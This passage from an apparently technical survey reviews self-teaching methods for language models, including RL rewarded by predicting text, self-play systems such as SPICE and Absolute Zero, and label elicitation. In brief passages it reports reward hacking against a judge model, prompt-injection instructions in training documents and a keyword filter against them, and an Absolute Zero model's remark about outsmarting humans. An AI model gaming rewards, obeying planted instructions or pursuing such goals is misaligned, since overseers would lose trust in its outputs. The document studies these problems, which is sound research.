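$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\ell_s$$

If no question is about a passage, then $n_s = 0$ and the passage drops out of the sum, so the model never practises it and can lower its loss just as well without learning it. A passage with many questions takes effort away from the others. In the stray-markup test on *Cartridges*, each model wrote 4,096 questions, and on average only about 600 were about the actual paper.

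Wrong answers also do damage because the learner imitates whatever answer it is given. If the answering model invents a figure or obeys an instruction in the document, the learner trains to do the same when it isn't shown a document.

We don't know how much these problems would harm a trained model, because Alimaskina and colleagues measured the lessons but did not train a model on them. One result suggests that gaps in coverage are not always the main problem. When Lin and colleagues checked 100 SimpleWikiQA questions, the plain question-and-answer method covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading, yet its model scored far lower. Training on a fact in several forms seems to have mattered more there than including a few more facts.

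### What the fixes leave

Two changes to the questioning stage reduced the model's tendency to ask about stray markup. One has the model write four questions at once, each about a different aspect of the chunk. The other assigns each question a particular sentence, so the model no longer chooses what to ask about.

| Questions about the stray fragment (%) | *Cartridges* | LongHealth | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
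| Original procedure | 85.3 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Four different questions at once | 75.4 | 32.1 | 42.8 |
| One assigned sentence per question | 52.9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Even with assigned sentences, more than half of the *Cartridges* questions were about the fragment. A question about one sentence may also miss a relation between several, as Alimaskina and colleagues acknowledge. A model would need to practise such relations to reason about a document and not just recall it.

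*AFCS* (2026) takes a similar approach, with ten question-answer pairs for each fact, and measures how many of the source's facts the resulting text covers. Its prompt still lets the model skip facts as too broad or off the theme, so coverage depends partly on the model's choices. The measure also applies only to what the text contains, and a model trained on the text may not learn all of it.

Another remedy is to train on whole documents as well as questions. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to reconstruct complete documents from summaries or opening passages, then trained them on questions. They merged the result with the original model to restore its general abilities. Accuracy on questions about the documents was 3.6 percentage points higher on average than with training on questions alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra training,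 since more passes over the same questions raised accuracy by between four and five points on one of the two collections. Reconstruction makes every passage count in training, but it also teaches the model any mistakes the documents contain.

The simplest defence against instructions hidden in the text worked best. A filter that deletes sentences and paragraphs matching a list of keywords and patterns cut the rate at which the model followed these instructions from 88% to 13%, and kept practically all of the clean text. A trained classifier left the rate at 22%, and a language model asked to find the intruding text left it at 66%. The instructions that got past the keyword filter were mostly made to look like a system message or a list of frequently asked questions, though some were rules that forbade the requested task. The researchers tested the filter only on their own 17 kinds of instruction,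 so other wordings might escape it more often. Manuals and legal policies would also be harder to filter, because their rules are the content the model is supposed to learn.

None of these fixes detects an accidental misreading of a clear passage or a false statement in a well-written one. Autolearn is the only method here that attempts to detect falsehoods, and it filtered none of them out of the training data.

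## Reinforcement learning rewarded by predicting raw text

In the methods for studying documents, a model writes the lessons, and usually nothing checks them. A document can also be used to check a model's predictions. The researcher shows the model the start of a text, has it reason about what comes next, and compares its prediction with what the author wrote. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning behind successful predictions more likely. Ordinary pretraining also trains a model to predict text, but the model predicts each token without writing out any reasoning first.

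Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards normally requires people to collect problems with known answers. If the next words of a text count as the known answer, any text can supply problems.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training: one token at a time

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, illustrate the idea with a text that begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with the word "size". Training on this one prediction works as follows:

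1. The model sees only the first five words.
2. It writes eight separate chains of reasoning about what kind of text this is and which phrases would fit. Each chain ends with a prediction.
3. A program compares each prediction with the text. "Size" earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
4. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, as in R1-Zero. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

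A prediction can be several tokens long, but it earns a reward only if it matches the text exactly and ends where one of the text's tokens ends. "Magnitude" would be equally good physics, but it gets no reward because it doesn't match the text.

Most tokens are too easy to be worth eight chains of reasoning. To find the harder ones, the researchers had a small model with 1.5 billion parameters read the text first. They calculated the entropy of its 16 likeliest next tokens,

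$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token. Entropy is close to 0 when the model is nearly sure of one token, and 1.39 when it considers four equally likely. The researchers trained only on positions above a threshold. This saves computation and avoids uninformative groups in which every attempt is right.

The text came from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had 14 billion parameters and could already reason at length. Dong and colleagues acknowledge both choices as limitations, since they leave it unclear whether the method works on general text or when training starts from a base model.

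Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse. On the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the model was right 41.6% of the time without reasoning and 3.3% with it. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. On the hardest set, accuracy was 20.4% without reasoning, and training raised accuracy with reasoning from 1.4% to 23.8%. Most of the improvement therefore made up for the initial drop, and the model ended three to four points above its accuracy without reasoning. It also improved on two broad multiple-choice exams, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

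### Predicting whole sentences

A single token often gives a model little to reason about, and exact matching treats a synonym as a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, instead has the model predict a longer segment, usually one sentence. In one task, the model sees only the text before the segment. In the other, it also sees the sentence after it. The published version (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the first task.

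A second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the actual next sentence, because a word-for-word comparison would reject a correct prediction that is phrased differently. One example in the 2026 version is a puzzle about the total number of legs on a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny arachnids). In the solution, the author works out that the total must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The next sentence gives 82 as the only one of the pupils' five answers that does so, which makes Edith right. The model checked all five answers and predicted a sentence saying that only Edith's answer satisfies the condition, which a judge can accept despite the different wording.

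Comparing meanings was also too strict at first. The researchers originally required the prediction to have the same content as the next sentence, so a model that correctly predicted the next two sentences earned nothing. But sentences contain different amounts of reasoning, and one may give a single formula while the next covers a whole stage of the solution. Under the revised rule, the judge receives several following sentences and awards 1 if the prediction matches the beginning of that passage.

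The revised rule improved the benchmark scores. In the 2026 experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, all eight attempts still failed on roughly 70% or more of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts.

Using a judge reintroduces an opinion that can be wrong and that the model may learn to exploit. For example, a vague sentence might pass as equivalent to a precise one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as reward hacking. The method also depends indirectly on human annotation, because developers had tuned the judges to follow instructions. But this judge has an easier task than most, since it compares a prediction with a real sentence instead of deciding whether an answer is good. That may be why a strong judge helped so little. After 128 training steps, the small model averaged 41.7% across eight benchmarks with a 120-billion-parameter judge, and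 41.1% and 41.5% with two judges of under two billion parameters.

### RLP: rewarding reasoning that improves a prediction

NVIDIA's method needs neither an exact match nor a judge. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a chain of reasoning $c$ by how much it raises the probability of the real next token $w$:

$$r(c) = \log \frac{P(w \mid u, c)}{B(w \mid u)}$$

Here $u$ is the text so far, $P$ is the model in training, and $B$ is a baseline that predicts without reasoning. If the baseline gives the real token a probability of 20% and the reasoning raises this to 50%, the reward is 0.92. If the reasoning lowers it to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The reward can therefore be positive when reasoning makes the real token more likely, even if another token is still the most likely.

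The baseline is a slow-moving average of the model's own parameters. After each update, its new values are weighted 99.9% to its old values and 0.1% to the current model's. A frozen baseline would become too easy to beat as the model improved, while one that always matched the model would push the reward towards zero.

The researchers picked one token per document at random, with no filter for difficulty, and had the model write 16 chains of reasoning about it. When each chain could be up to 2,048 tokens long, training raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics and science tests from 34.0% to 42.2%. With a limit of 64 tokens, the score fell to 11.5%.

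The largest gain was on Nemotron-Nano-12B, NVIDIA's own 12-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues then gave the versions with and without RLP the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The version with RLP reached 68.1% and the version without it 65.3%, so the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. For the small Qwen3 model, the lead over continued next-token training also shrank, from 5.2 points to 2.6. These figures contradict the paper's description of the gains as compounding with later training. Ordinary later training apparently supplies most of what RLP had added, which may be the habit of reasoning before answering.

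### Larger models and ordinary Wikipedia text

The largest model in these studies has 30 billion parameters. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained base models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Apart from a short warm-up for one model, they applied the method with no prior fine-tuning and no judge.

They first tested the selection rule from Reinforcement Pre-Training, choosing among the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Training collapsed because the attempts in each group became all correct or all incorrect. In a worked mathematics solution, a token that is hard to predict usually takes some thought, but on Wikipedia it may be an arbitrary name or a typing error that reasoning cannot recover.

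Xing and colleagues therefore had the model choose which words to hide. The same model then tries to restore them, and earns 1 for an exact match. The choice of words earns a reward of its own:

$$r_{\text{choice}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A phrase that two attempts in eight restore earns 0.75, one that six restore earns 0.25, and one that none restores earns nothing. The model therefore learns to pick phrases that are difficult but possible to infer. This is close to self-play with questions drawn from documents.

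A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 6.0 on SuperGPQA and 10.6 on a group of mathematics tests. As with RLP, much of the early lead disappeared after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, leaving advantages of 2.4, 3.0 and 2.8 points.

The 2026 studies did not use larger models. Li and colleagues used models of up to eight billion parameters, citing limited computing resources. *LoopRPT* (2026) applied the idea to models of up to 2.6 billion parameters that pass their internal state through the same layers several times instead of writing out their reasoning. It raised accuracy on hard tokens by 3.6 points. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also moved reinforcement learning into pretraining, but it used a fine-tuned Llama 3 model to judge quality, so the reward did not come from the text alone.

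All these runs used little text compared with pretraining. Li and colleagues prepared one billion tokens in 2026 and trained on about 6% of them, whereas NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron-Nano-12B on 20 trillion tokens.

### Gains over ordinary pretraining

Three of the studies compared their method with further training on next-token prediction. The scores below are percentages. The first row comes from 200 questions with checkable answers, and the others are averages over several benchmarks.

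| Method and model | Before | After next-token prediction | After reinforcement learning on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 10.7 | 56.3 |
| Next-sentence prediction, Qwen3-1.7B | 40.0 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| Next-sentence prediction, Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Next-sentence prediction, Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | 34.2 | 38.0 | 43.4 |

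In the first four rows, next-token prediction left the model worse than before. These models had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and ordinary training on raw text probably eroded those skills. Comparing a method with this weakened baseline exaggerates its benefit. For example, Li and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points on Qwen3-8B, but 1.8 of those points come from the baseline's decline, so the gain over the starting model was 2.8 points.

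Before training models on next-sentence prediction, Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on 100,000 instruction-following examples, because a base model could not do the task reliably. The "before" scores come from these fine-tuned models. The 2025 version also added curated questions and answers to its mathematics data. It reported larger gains for a four-billion-parameter model, including a rise from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But it did not compare these gains with those from next-token prediction on the same text.

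RLP has the strongest comparison, because next-token prediction did help in that experiment and RLP still scored five points higher. The researchers trained the next-token baseline on six billion tokens to match the computation that RLP used on 170 million. However, both learned from a dataset of question-and-answer style reasoning exercises, which is not typical of raw text. With web data, RLP scored 42.1%, still above that baseline.

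In a second comparison, both methods used the same 170 million tokens, and RLP scored more than eight points higher than the baseline. This comparison is less informative because, at the batch size given in the paper, the baseline would have made only about 28 updates, compared with 200 for RLP.

The studies disagree about which method is best. Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA found that, with equal computation, RLP scored 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7%. Li and colleagues reported 39.0% for Reinforcement Pre-Training, 37.6% for RLP and 42.6% for their own method. But they copied the RLP score from the NVIDIA paper, where the model had not gone through the preliminary fine-tuning they used. When they tested Reinforcement Pre-Training themselves, it left the model one point below its starting score, which fits Xing and colleagues' finding that the method works poorly on ordinary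 text.

None of these methods replaces pretraining, because every experiment starts from a model that has already had much of it. The earliest starting point was a Nemotron model trained on 4 trillion of its planned 20 trillion tokens. RLP raised that model's average score from 12.1% to 24.1%.

### The cost of reasoning about every prediction

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from every token of a document in one pass. With these methods, it writes several chains of reasoning, each hundreds or thousands of tokens long, to learn from a single token or sentence.

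For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues estimate that a full pass over their billion tokens would take 26,126 GPU hours, compared with 51 for next-token prediction. They call this 512-fold difference a fundamental limitation. Covering only 6% of the text would still take about 1,500 GPU hours. With equal GPU hours, their method still scored higher, but they attribute this to the baseline losing earlier knowledge.

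NVIDIA matched the computation used for 170 million tokens with RLP to that used for six billion tokens of ordinary training, which implies that RLP takes about 35 times as much computation per token of text. An RLP training step took only 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of documents, but RLP rewards only one token per document. Applying it to every token would multiply the work by the length of the document.

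These methods can easily get training problems from text, so they depend less on scarce expert annotation, but they need far more computation to learn from each page.

### What the text rewards

The model's opinions can't change the target, which is the great strength of this reward. In Autonomous Learning, a model that misreads a passage then trains on its misreading. With this reward, a confident wrong prediction earns nothing, or a negative reward under RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues make this point in reply to the worry that a model might learn to agree with itself. A judge's reward is less secure, although the judge can still compare the prediction with the author's words.

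As with R1-Zero, the model also has no human reasoning to copy, so the limit on imitating annotators doesn't apply directly to the reasoning.

*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) objects that predicting the next token is only a stand-in for good reasoning, because a text can continue in many valid ways. More seriously, the reward favours whatever the text's author wrote, including any mistakes.

The effect depends on the type of reward. Let $Q(y)$ be the share of authors who would continue a given text with $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model predicts $y$. With exact matching, the expected reward is

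$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,Q(y)$$

The average reward is highest when the model always gives the most common continuation. This removes occasional slips but keeps shared misconceptions, like the low-temperature vote in the chess experiment. Suppose that at some point in a text, 60% of authors would repeat a myth and 40% would state the truth. The average reward would be 0.6 for always predicting the myth, compared with 0.4 for always predicting the truth.

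RLP's expected reward is highest when the model's probabilities match how often writers produce each continuation, which is also the optimum of ordinary pretraining. Suppose 60% of writers repeat a myth and 40% state the truth, and the baseline gives each a probability of 50%. Reasoning that raises the truth's probability to 90% gets an average reward of −0.73, while reasoning that lowers it to 40% gets +0.02. Training would therefore discourage the reasoning that favors the truth.

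A model can learn both what people believe and what is true, but rewarding it for predicting text does not favor the truth when the two differ. This matters least where authors are usually right and reasoning is the best way to predict what they write, as in worked solutions to math problems. It matters more in subjects where most of the text is out of date or repeats a common error.

The model also gets no reward for a discovery itself. If it finds a shorter proof than the author's, it is rewarded only if its prediction still matches the text. To surpass the authors, the model would have to apply reasoning skills learned on known text to new problems.

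None of these studies showed performance beyond human level or tested people on the same tasks. Language models may well predict the next token better than people do, but that would be little evidence of how well they do expert work. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Li and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model scored 27.2%, and 29.9% after further training with known answers. The much larger R1-Zero scored 77.9%.

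## Self-play with and without documents

When a model is rewarded for predicting a text, it can only practise working out what comes next. In self-play the model also sets the tasks, so it can write questions about anything a document implies and adjust their difficulty to its own ability. But a model that writes its own questions may also supply wrong answers to them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by taking the correct answers from documents or by running code to compute them.

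### SPICE: a question-writer that has read the document

*SPICE*, a method that Meta published in October 2025, has one model play two roles with the same parameters. The Challenger writes questions and the Reasoner answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The Challenger reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The question offers four choices or asks for a number, an expression or a short piece of text.
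2. The Reasoner answers eight times without seeing the passage.
3. A program compares each attempt with the Challenger's answer. A match earns the Reasoner 1, and anything else earns 0.
4. The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Reasoner succeeded.

If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the Challenger earns

$$r_C = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p) - 0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the Reasoner's scores, which is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. A question that the Reasoner gets right four times in eight therefore earns the Challenger a reward of 1. The reward is 0.82 for two successes in eight, 0.37 for one, and 0.04 if the Reasoner gets the question right every time or wrong every time. The Reasoner learns nothing from those last questions, as in R1-Zero's training. As the Reasoner improves, old questions become too easy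 and the Challenger has to find harder ones.

One passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must look as large as the Sun for a solar eclipse to occur. After 50 training steps, the Challenger asked for the diameter of the Moon. After 480 steps, it used the same passage to ask about an alien planet. The planet's moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and perfectly eclipses a star as wide as our Sun. How far away is the star? The moon and the star must have the same ratio of width to distance:

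$$\frac{3{,}475}{374{,}000} = \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{d}$$

This gives a distance $d$ of about 149.7 million km, and the nearest option is the passage's figure of 149.6 million. Early in training, the Reasoner guessed that stars are about 1,000 times farther away than moons and chose 374 million. Later it wrote out the equation and chose correctly. The alien system is really our own, though, so a Reasoner that noticed this could have answered from memory.

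### Why the question-writer needs to know more than the solver

Without a document, the question-writer and the solver have the same information. Suppose the model has learned that the usual dose of a drug is 5 mg, when it is 50 mg. It marks 5 mg as correct when it writes the question and answers 5 mg when it solves it, so training rewards the mistake. If it writes a question about a drug it has no information about, it has no reliable answer to mark against. *SPICE* concludes that a closed loop "can only recombine what it already holds".

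With a passage that gives the dose as 50 mg, the Challenger can set a question that the model could not have marked before, and the Reasoner gets no reward for answering from its false belief. Autonomous Learning uses the same difference between an open-book and a closed-book view, but it trains the model to repeat the open-book answer. In SPICE, the Reasoner never sees the Challenger's answer during an attempt. Training reinforces the Reasoner's own lines of reasoning that reach that answer, so it can learn reasoning that the passage doesn't contain.

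Even with the extra information, the Challenger may misread the passage or ask something that nobody could answer without seeing it. The reward does little to discourage such questions when they are multiple-choice. If the Reasoner picks one of four options at random, it will match the Challenger's answer in about two of eight attempts. The Challenger then gets an average reward of 0.68, far more than for an easy question that the Reasoner always gets right.

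*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added a check for this problem. Its question-writer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches the web for facts about it and writes a question. The solver first tries the question with the writer's search results, mixed with some unrelated documents. If the solver fails, the researchers discard the question. If it succeeds, it has to answer again by doing its own search without those results, and the writer's reward is higher the more often the solver fails this second test.

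This check stops the writer from being rewarded for impossible questions, but it can't show that a question has only one right answer. If the question is "Which city lies on the Rhine?" and the search results are about Cologne, the solver will pass the check by answering "Cologne". Without the results it may answer "Basel", which is also correct, but training will count it as wrong.

SPICE's successor, *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), bases the reward on the difference in information. The model acts as designer by reading a document and writing a small interactive program to practise in, together with a hint. It then attempts the task with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the two results. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't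 help, and for easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method that trained on a fixed set of tasks. Liu and colleagues found that sampling documents was critical to this success, even though the programs, not the documents, scored the model's attempts. Documents can therefore provide varied task ideas as well as answers.

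### How much the documents helped SPICE

SPICE trained four base models on 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general, and compared its method with three others. The first kept SPICE's documents but had a fixed 32-billion-parameter model write the questions. The other two, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, use no documents. R-Zero treats the model's most common answer as correct, and Absolute Zero sets itself programming tasks. The scores are average percentages over seven mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning.

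| Base model | Before | Fixed stronger question-writer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

A four-billion-parameter model that learned to write its own questions did better than one taught by a fixed model eight times its size. Lin and colleagues found something similar with Active Reading, where a small model learned more from study material it wrote itself than from material written by a larger model. Neither study included questions written by people.

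A more direct test of the documents' effect removed only the documents from the method. Qwen3-4B reached 40.7% without them and 43.9% with them. The full system's 44.9% also reflects a mixture of question formats and the reward described above.

The researchers also tested whether both roles were improving. When they froze the Reasoner at step 200 and gave it questions from later Challengers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. The later questions may have been harder, or they may have been flawed. When the researchers froze the Challenger instead, later Reasoners raised the success rate on its questions from 55% to 85%, which would be hard to do if most of the Challenger's answers were arbitrary. This is better evidence of a working loop than Ji and colleagues obtained, although 640 training steps are too few to show how long the improvement would last.

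The averages in the table may be unreliable. They summarise 44 scores, one for each model on each test, and in 19 of these SPICE's score equals the best of the other columns to the decimal. Some ties are likely on a competition with 40 questions, but not on an exam with thousands, such as MMLU-Pro. *SPICE* also reports 11 scores for a version trained with Absolute Zero's reward, and all 11 are identical to those of the separate Absolute Zero system. Two different training runs would almost never agree so exactly, so some of the figures are probably mislabelled or copied by mistake. The *SPICE* overview, last updated in June 2026, repeats these averages.

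An independent comparison found a much smaller advantage for SPICE. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran SPICE and R-Zero on the same four base models. SPICE scored higher on all four, but its average lead was 1.3 points, compared with 3.8 in the original study. On Qwen3-4B, for example, SPICE scored 41.8% and R-Zero 40.6%.

Part of the difference arises because this run of SPICE used only the mathematical half of the documents. However, SPICE reports 43.2% for Qwen3-4B with that half alone, still 3.7 points above the score it reports for R-Zero. Documents therefore seem to help, but probably by less than the original figures suggest.

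WIST searches the open web for documents on topics that are difficult but learnable for the model. It scored about one point higher than SPICE on three of the four models. When the researchers focused it on medicine, Qwen3-8B's score on medical questions rose by 14.8 points. That result matters because most self-play on language models has been in mathematics or code.

### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

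Code offers a way to do without documents, because a computer can work out an answer that neither role knows. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write short Python programs and solve three kinds of task about them. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 4, and has to predict the output, 9.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 9, and has to find an input that produces it.
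- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

For the first two kinds of task, the question-writer supplies a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results when run twice. Abduction adds its own inequality, because running a program forwards can be much easier than working backwards from its result. Yudkowsky's example of the two primes relies on the same fact.

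As in Xing and colleagues' method, the question-writer's reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is again the solver's success rate, but zero if every attempt fails. A task that the solver completes once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.88, whereas SPICE would give it 0.37. Rewarding such hard tasks is safer with code than with documents, because with code a wrong answer key can't be the cause of a low success rate.

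Zhao and colleagues present the method as a way to train without human-written problems, which might have little to teach a system more intelligent than people. They tested this more directly than SPICE did, by comparing their models with models trained on problems that people had collected. Their best seven-billion-parameter model, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, averaged 50.4% on tests of coding and mathematics. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, averaged 48.6%.

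But those two models had different starting points. The comparison looks less favourable when the starting model is the same.

| Starting model | Before | Best result with human-curated problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Human-curated problems did slightly better than Absolute Zero on two of the three models. Absolute Zero did clearly better on the third, but nobody in this comparison had trained that model on the 57,000 mathematics problems. The results show that a model can get most of the same benefit from tasks it sets itself, which matters if good problems are scarce. They don't show that human problems limit a model's performance. Training on code alone also raised the Coder model's average in mathematics, which it had not practised, from 23.9% to 39.1%.

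Larger Coder models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The two larger models started from almost the same score, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference between them. Unlike Ji and colleagues' own results, this supports the hope that self-teaching becomes more effective as models improve.

However, learning to set better tasks contributed little. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8% when both the solver and the question-writer were trained, and 45.4% when only the solver was trained and the question-writer just followed its prompt. Most of the benefit came from practising on tasks with reliable answers.

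Python checks only whether the model's answer is right, not what the model writes before it. While solving one task, the Llama version wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight, even if nobody has to write their tasks. A single remark is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but annotators who read and judged the responses could have discouraged it.

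### Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data: starting from nothing

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the last stage of training, since its models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed that earlier training too, starting with two small networks with random parameters. One network, the generator, writes programs, and the other, the learner, receives only what the programs print and predicts it one byte at a time.

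The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every possible program runs without an error. The program `+[.++]`, for instance, adds one to a memory cell and then repeatedly prints the cell and adds two, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The learner has to discover the rule behind the sequence to predict it well.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But random bytes are the hardest output of all, and they teach nothing. The reward they settled on measures whether a program's output continues what the learner has recently been learning:

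$$r = \big|\,\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \rangle\,\big|$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y)$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output $y$, which determines how training on $y$ would change the parameters. The term in brackets is the change in the parameters since the halfway point of the training so far, and $P$ rescales each parameter as the optimiser does. If the learner has already mastered a sequence, the gradient is close to zero. If the sequence is noise, the gradient points in a direction unrelated to the learner's recent progress. The reward is small in both cases, and high for patterns the learner is partway through learning.

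Within 512 rounds, the generator was writing programs that produced such patterns, in the form of Fibonacci and geometric sequences, while none of the 164 million randomly written programs did. The learner could also pick up new rules from examples without further training. It learned to add two numbers after about eight examples.

More surprisingly, the learner got better at predicting web text, images, audio and computer code, none of which it had ever trained on. Cowsik and colleagues describe the loss as a function of the computation $C$ used for training:

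$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in computation removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published results for models trained directly on text correspond to between 10% and 20%.

The faster rate doesn't mean that self-play could replace text, because self-play has a higher floor. The researchers distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Programs can generate those patterns, but no amount of self-play with programs would teach the learner that the capital of France is Paris, because nothing in its training depends on where the French government sits. This fits both the information-theory objection to self-teaching and Finzi and colleagues' reply to it.

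A more practical use of self-play is as a first stage before ordinary training. A 24-million-parameter model that began with self-play needed 421 million tokens of image data to reach its final level, compared with 588 million for one that began with random parameters. The two models' final losses differed only slightly, and the token counts don't include the computation spent on self-play. For text and code, training on sequences from a human-designed artificial grammar worked better than self-play.

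### What still comes from outside, and how far each system is from human level

All three systems avoid new human annotations, but people still supply a good deal.

| System | Text used in pretraining | What people supply for self-play | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Mostly human-made | Document collections, and prompts for writing questions | The passage, as the Challenger understands it |
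| Absolute Zero | Mostly human-made, including code | Three kinds of task, prompts, and one starting program that returns its input | Python |
| Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data | None | The programming language, the design of the reward, and natural data for choosing training settings | What the program prints |

The last entry in the third column qualifies the word "zero". Cowsik and colleagues chose settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the lowest loss on web text and human DNA. This data therefore influenced the training, even though the networks never trained on it.

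The source of the correct answers also limits how far each system could go. SPICE's Reasoner gets no reward for an answer better than the passage's, and *SPICE* concedes that "sampling documents is still building tasks out of human experience". Absolute Zero has no such limit within programming, because Python would mark an answer correctly even if no person could have found it. But Python can't check answers to questions outside programming, such as what caused the French Revolution.

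None of the three studies tested people on the tasks given to the models, and none of the systems came close to expert level. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, SPICE's best model scored 18.4% and the best seven-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 20.0%. The much larger R1-Zero had already reached 77.9%.

Self-Play Pretraining is even further from human level. Its models with one million parameters needed 5.34 bits to predict each byte of web text, which is like choosing among 40 equally likely characters. In 1951, Claude Shannon used experiments with human readers to estimate that English takes roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. The largest models in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues beyond that size.

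## Replacing human labels with the model's own consistent labels

SPICE takes its correct answers from documents, and Absolute Zero computes them by running code. Neither method works for questions such as which of two replies is more helpful, so developers usually pay people to judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own judgments instead. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and then trains the model on them. ICM assumes that the model already learned what "correct" or "helpful" means during pretraining, so further training only has to elicit that knowledge.

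### The score and the search

The researchers turn every task into claims that the model labels true or false. ICM gives a whole set of labelled claims $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high when the model, shown all the other claims with their labels, could have guessed each label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under simple rules, such as that two different answers to one sum can't both be right. The number $\alpha$, which normally starts at 50, balances the two terms.

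This example uses two pairs of claims: six pens at £2 each cost £12, and six pens at £2 each cost £8; 15 apples minus 4 leaves 11, and 15 apples minus 4 leaves 19. The rule is that exactly one claim in each pair is true. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
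| True, false, true, false | 90% | −0.42 | 0 |
| False, true, false, true | 60% | −2.04 | 0 |
| True, false, false, true | 40% | −3.67 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 |

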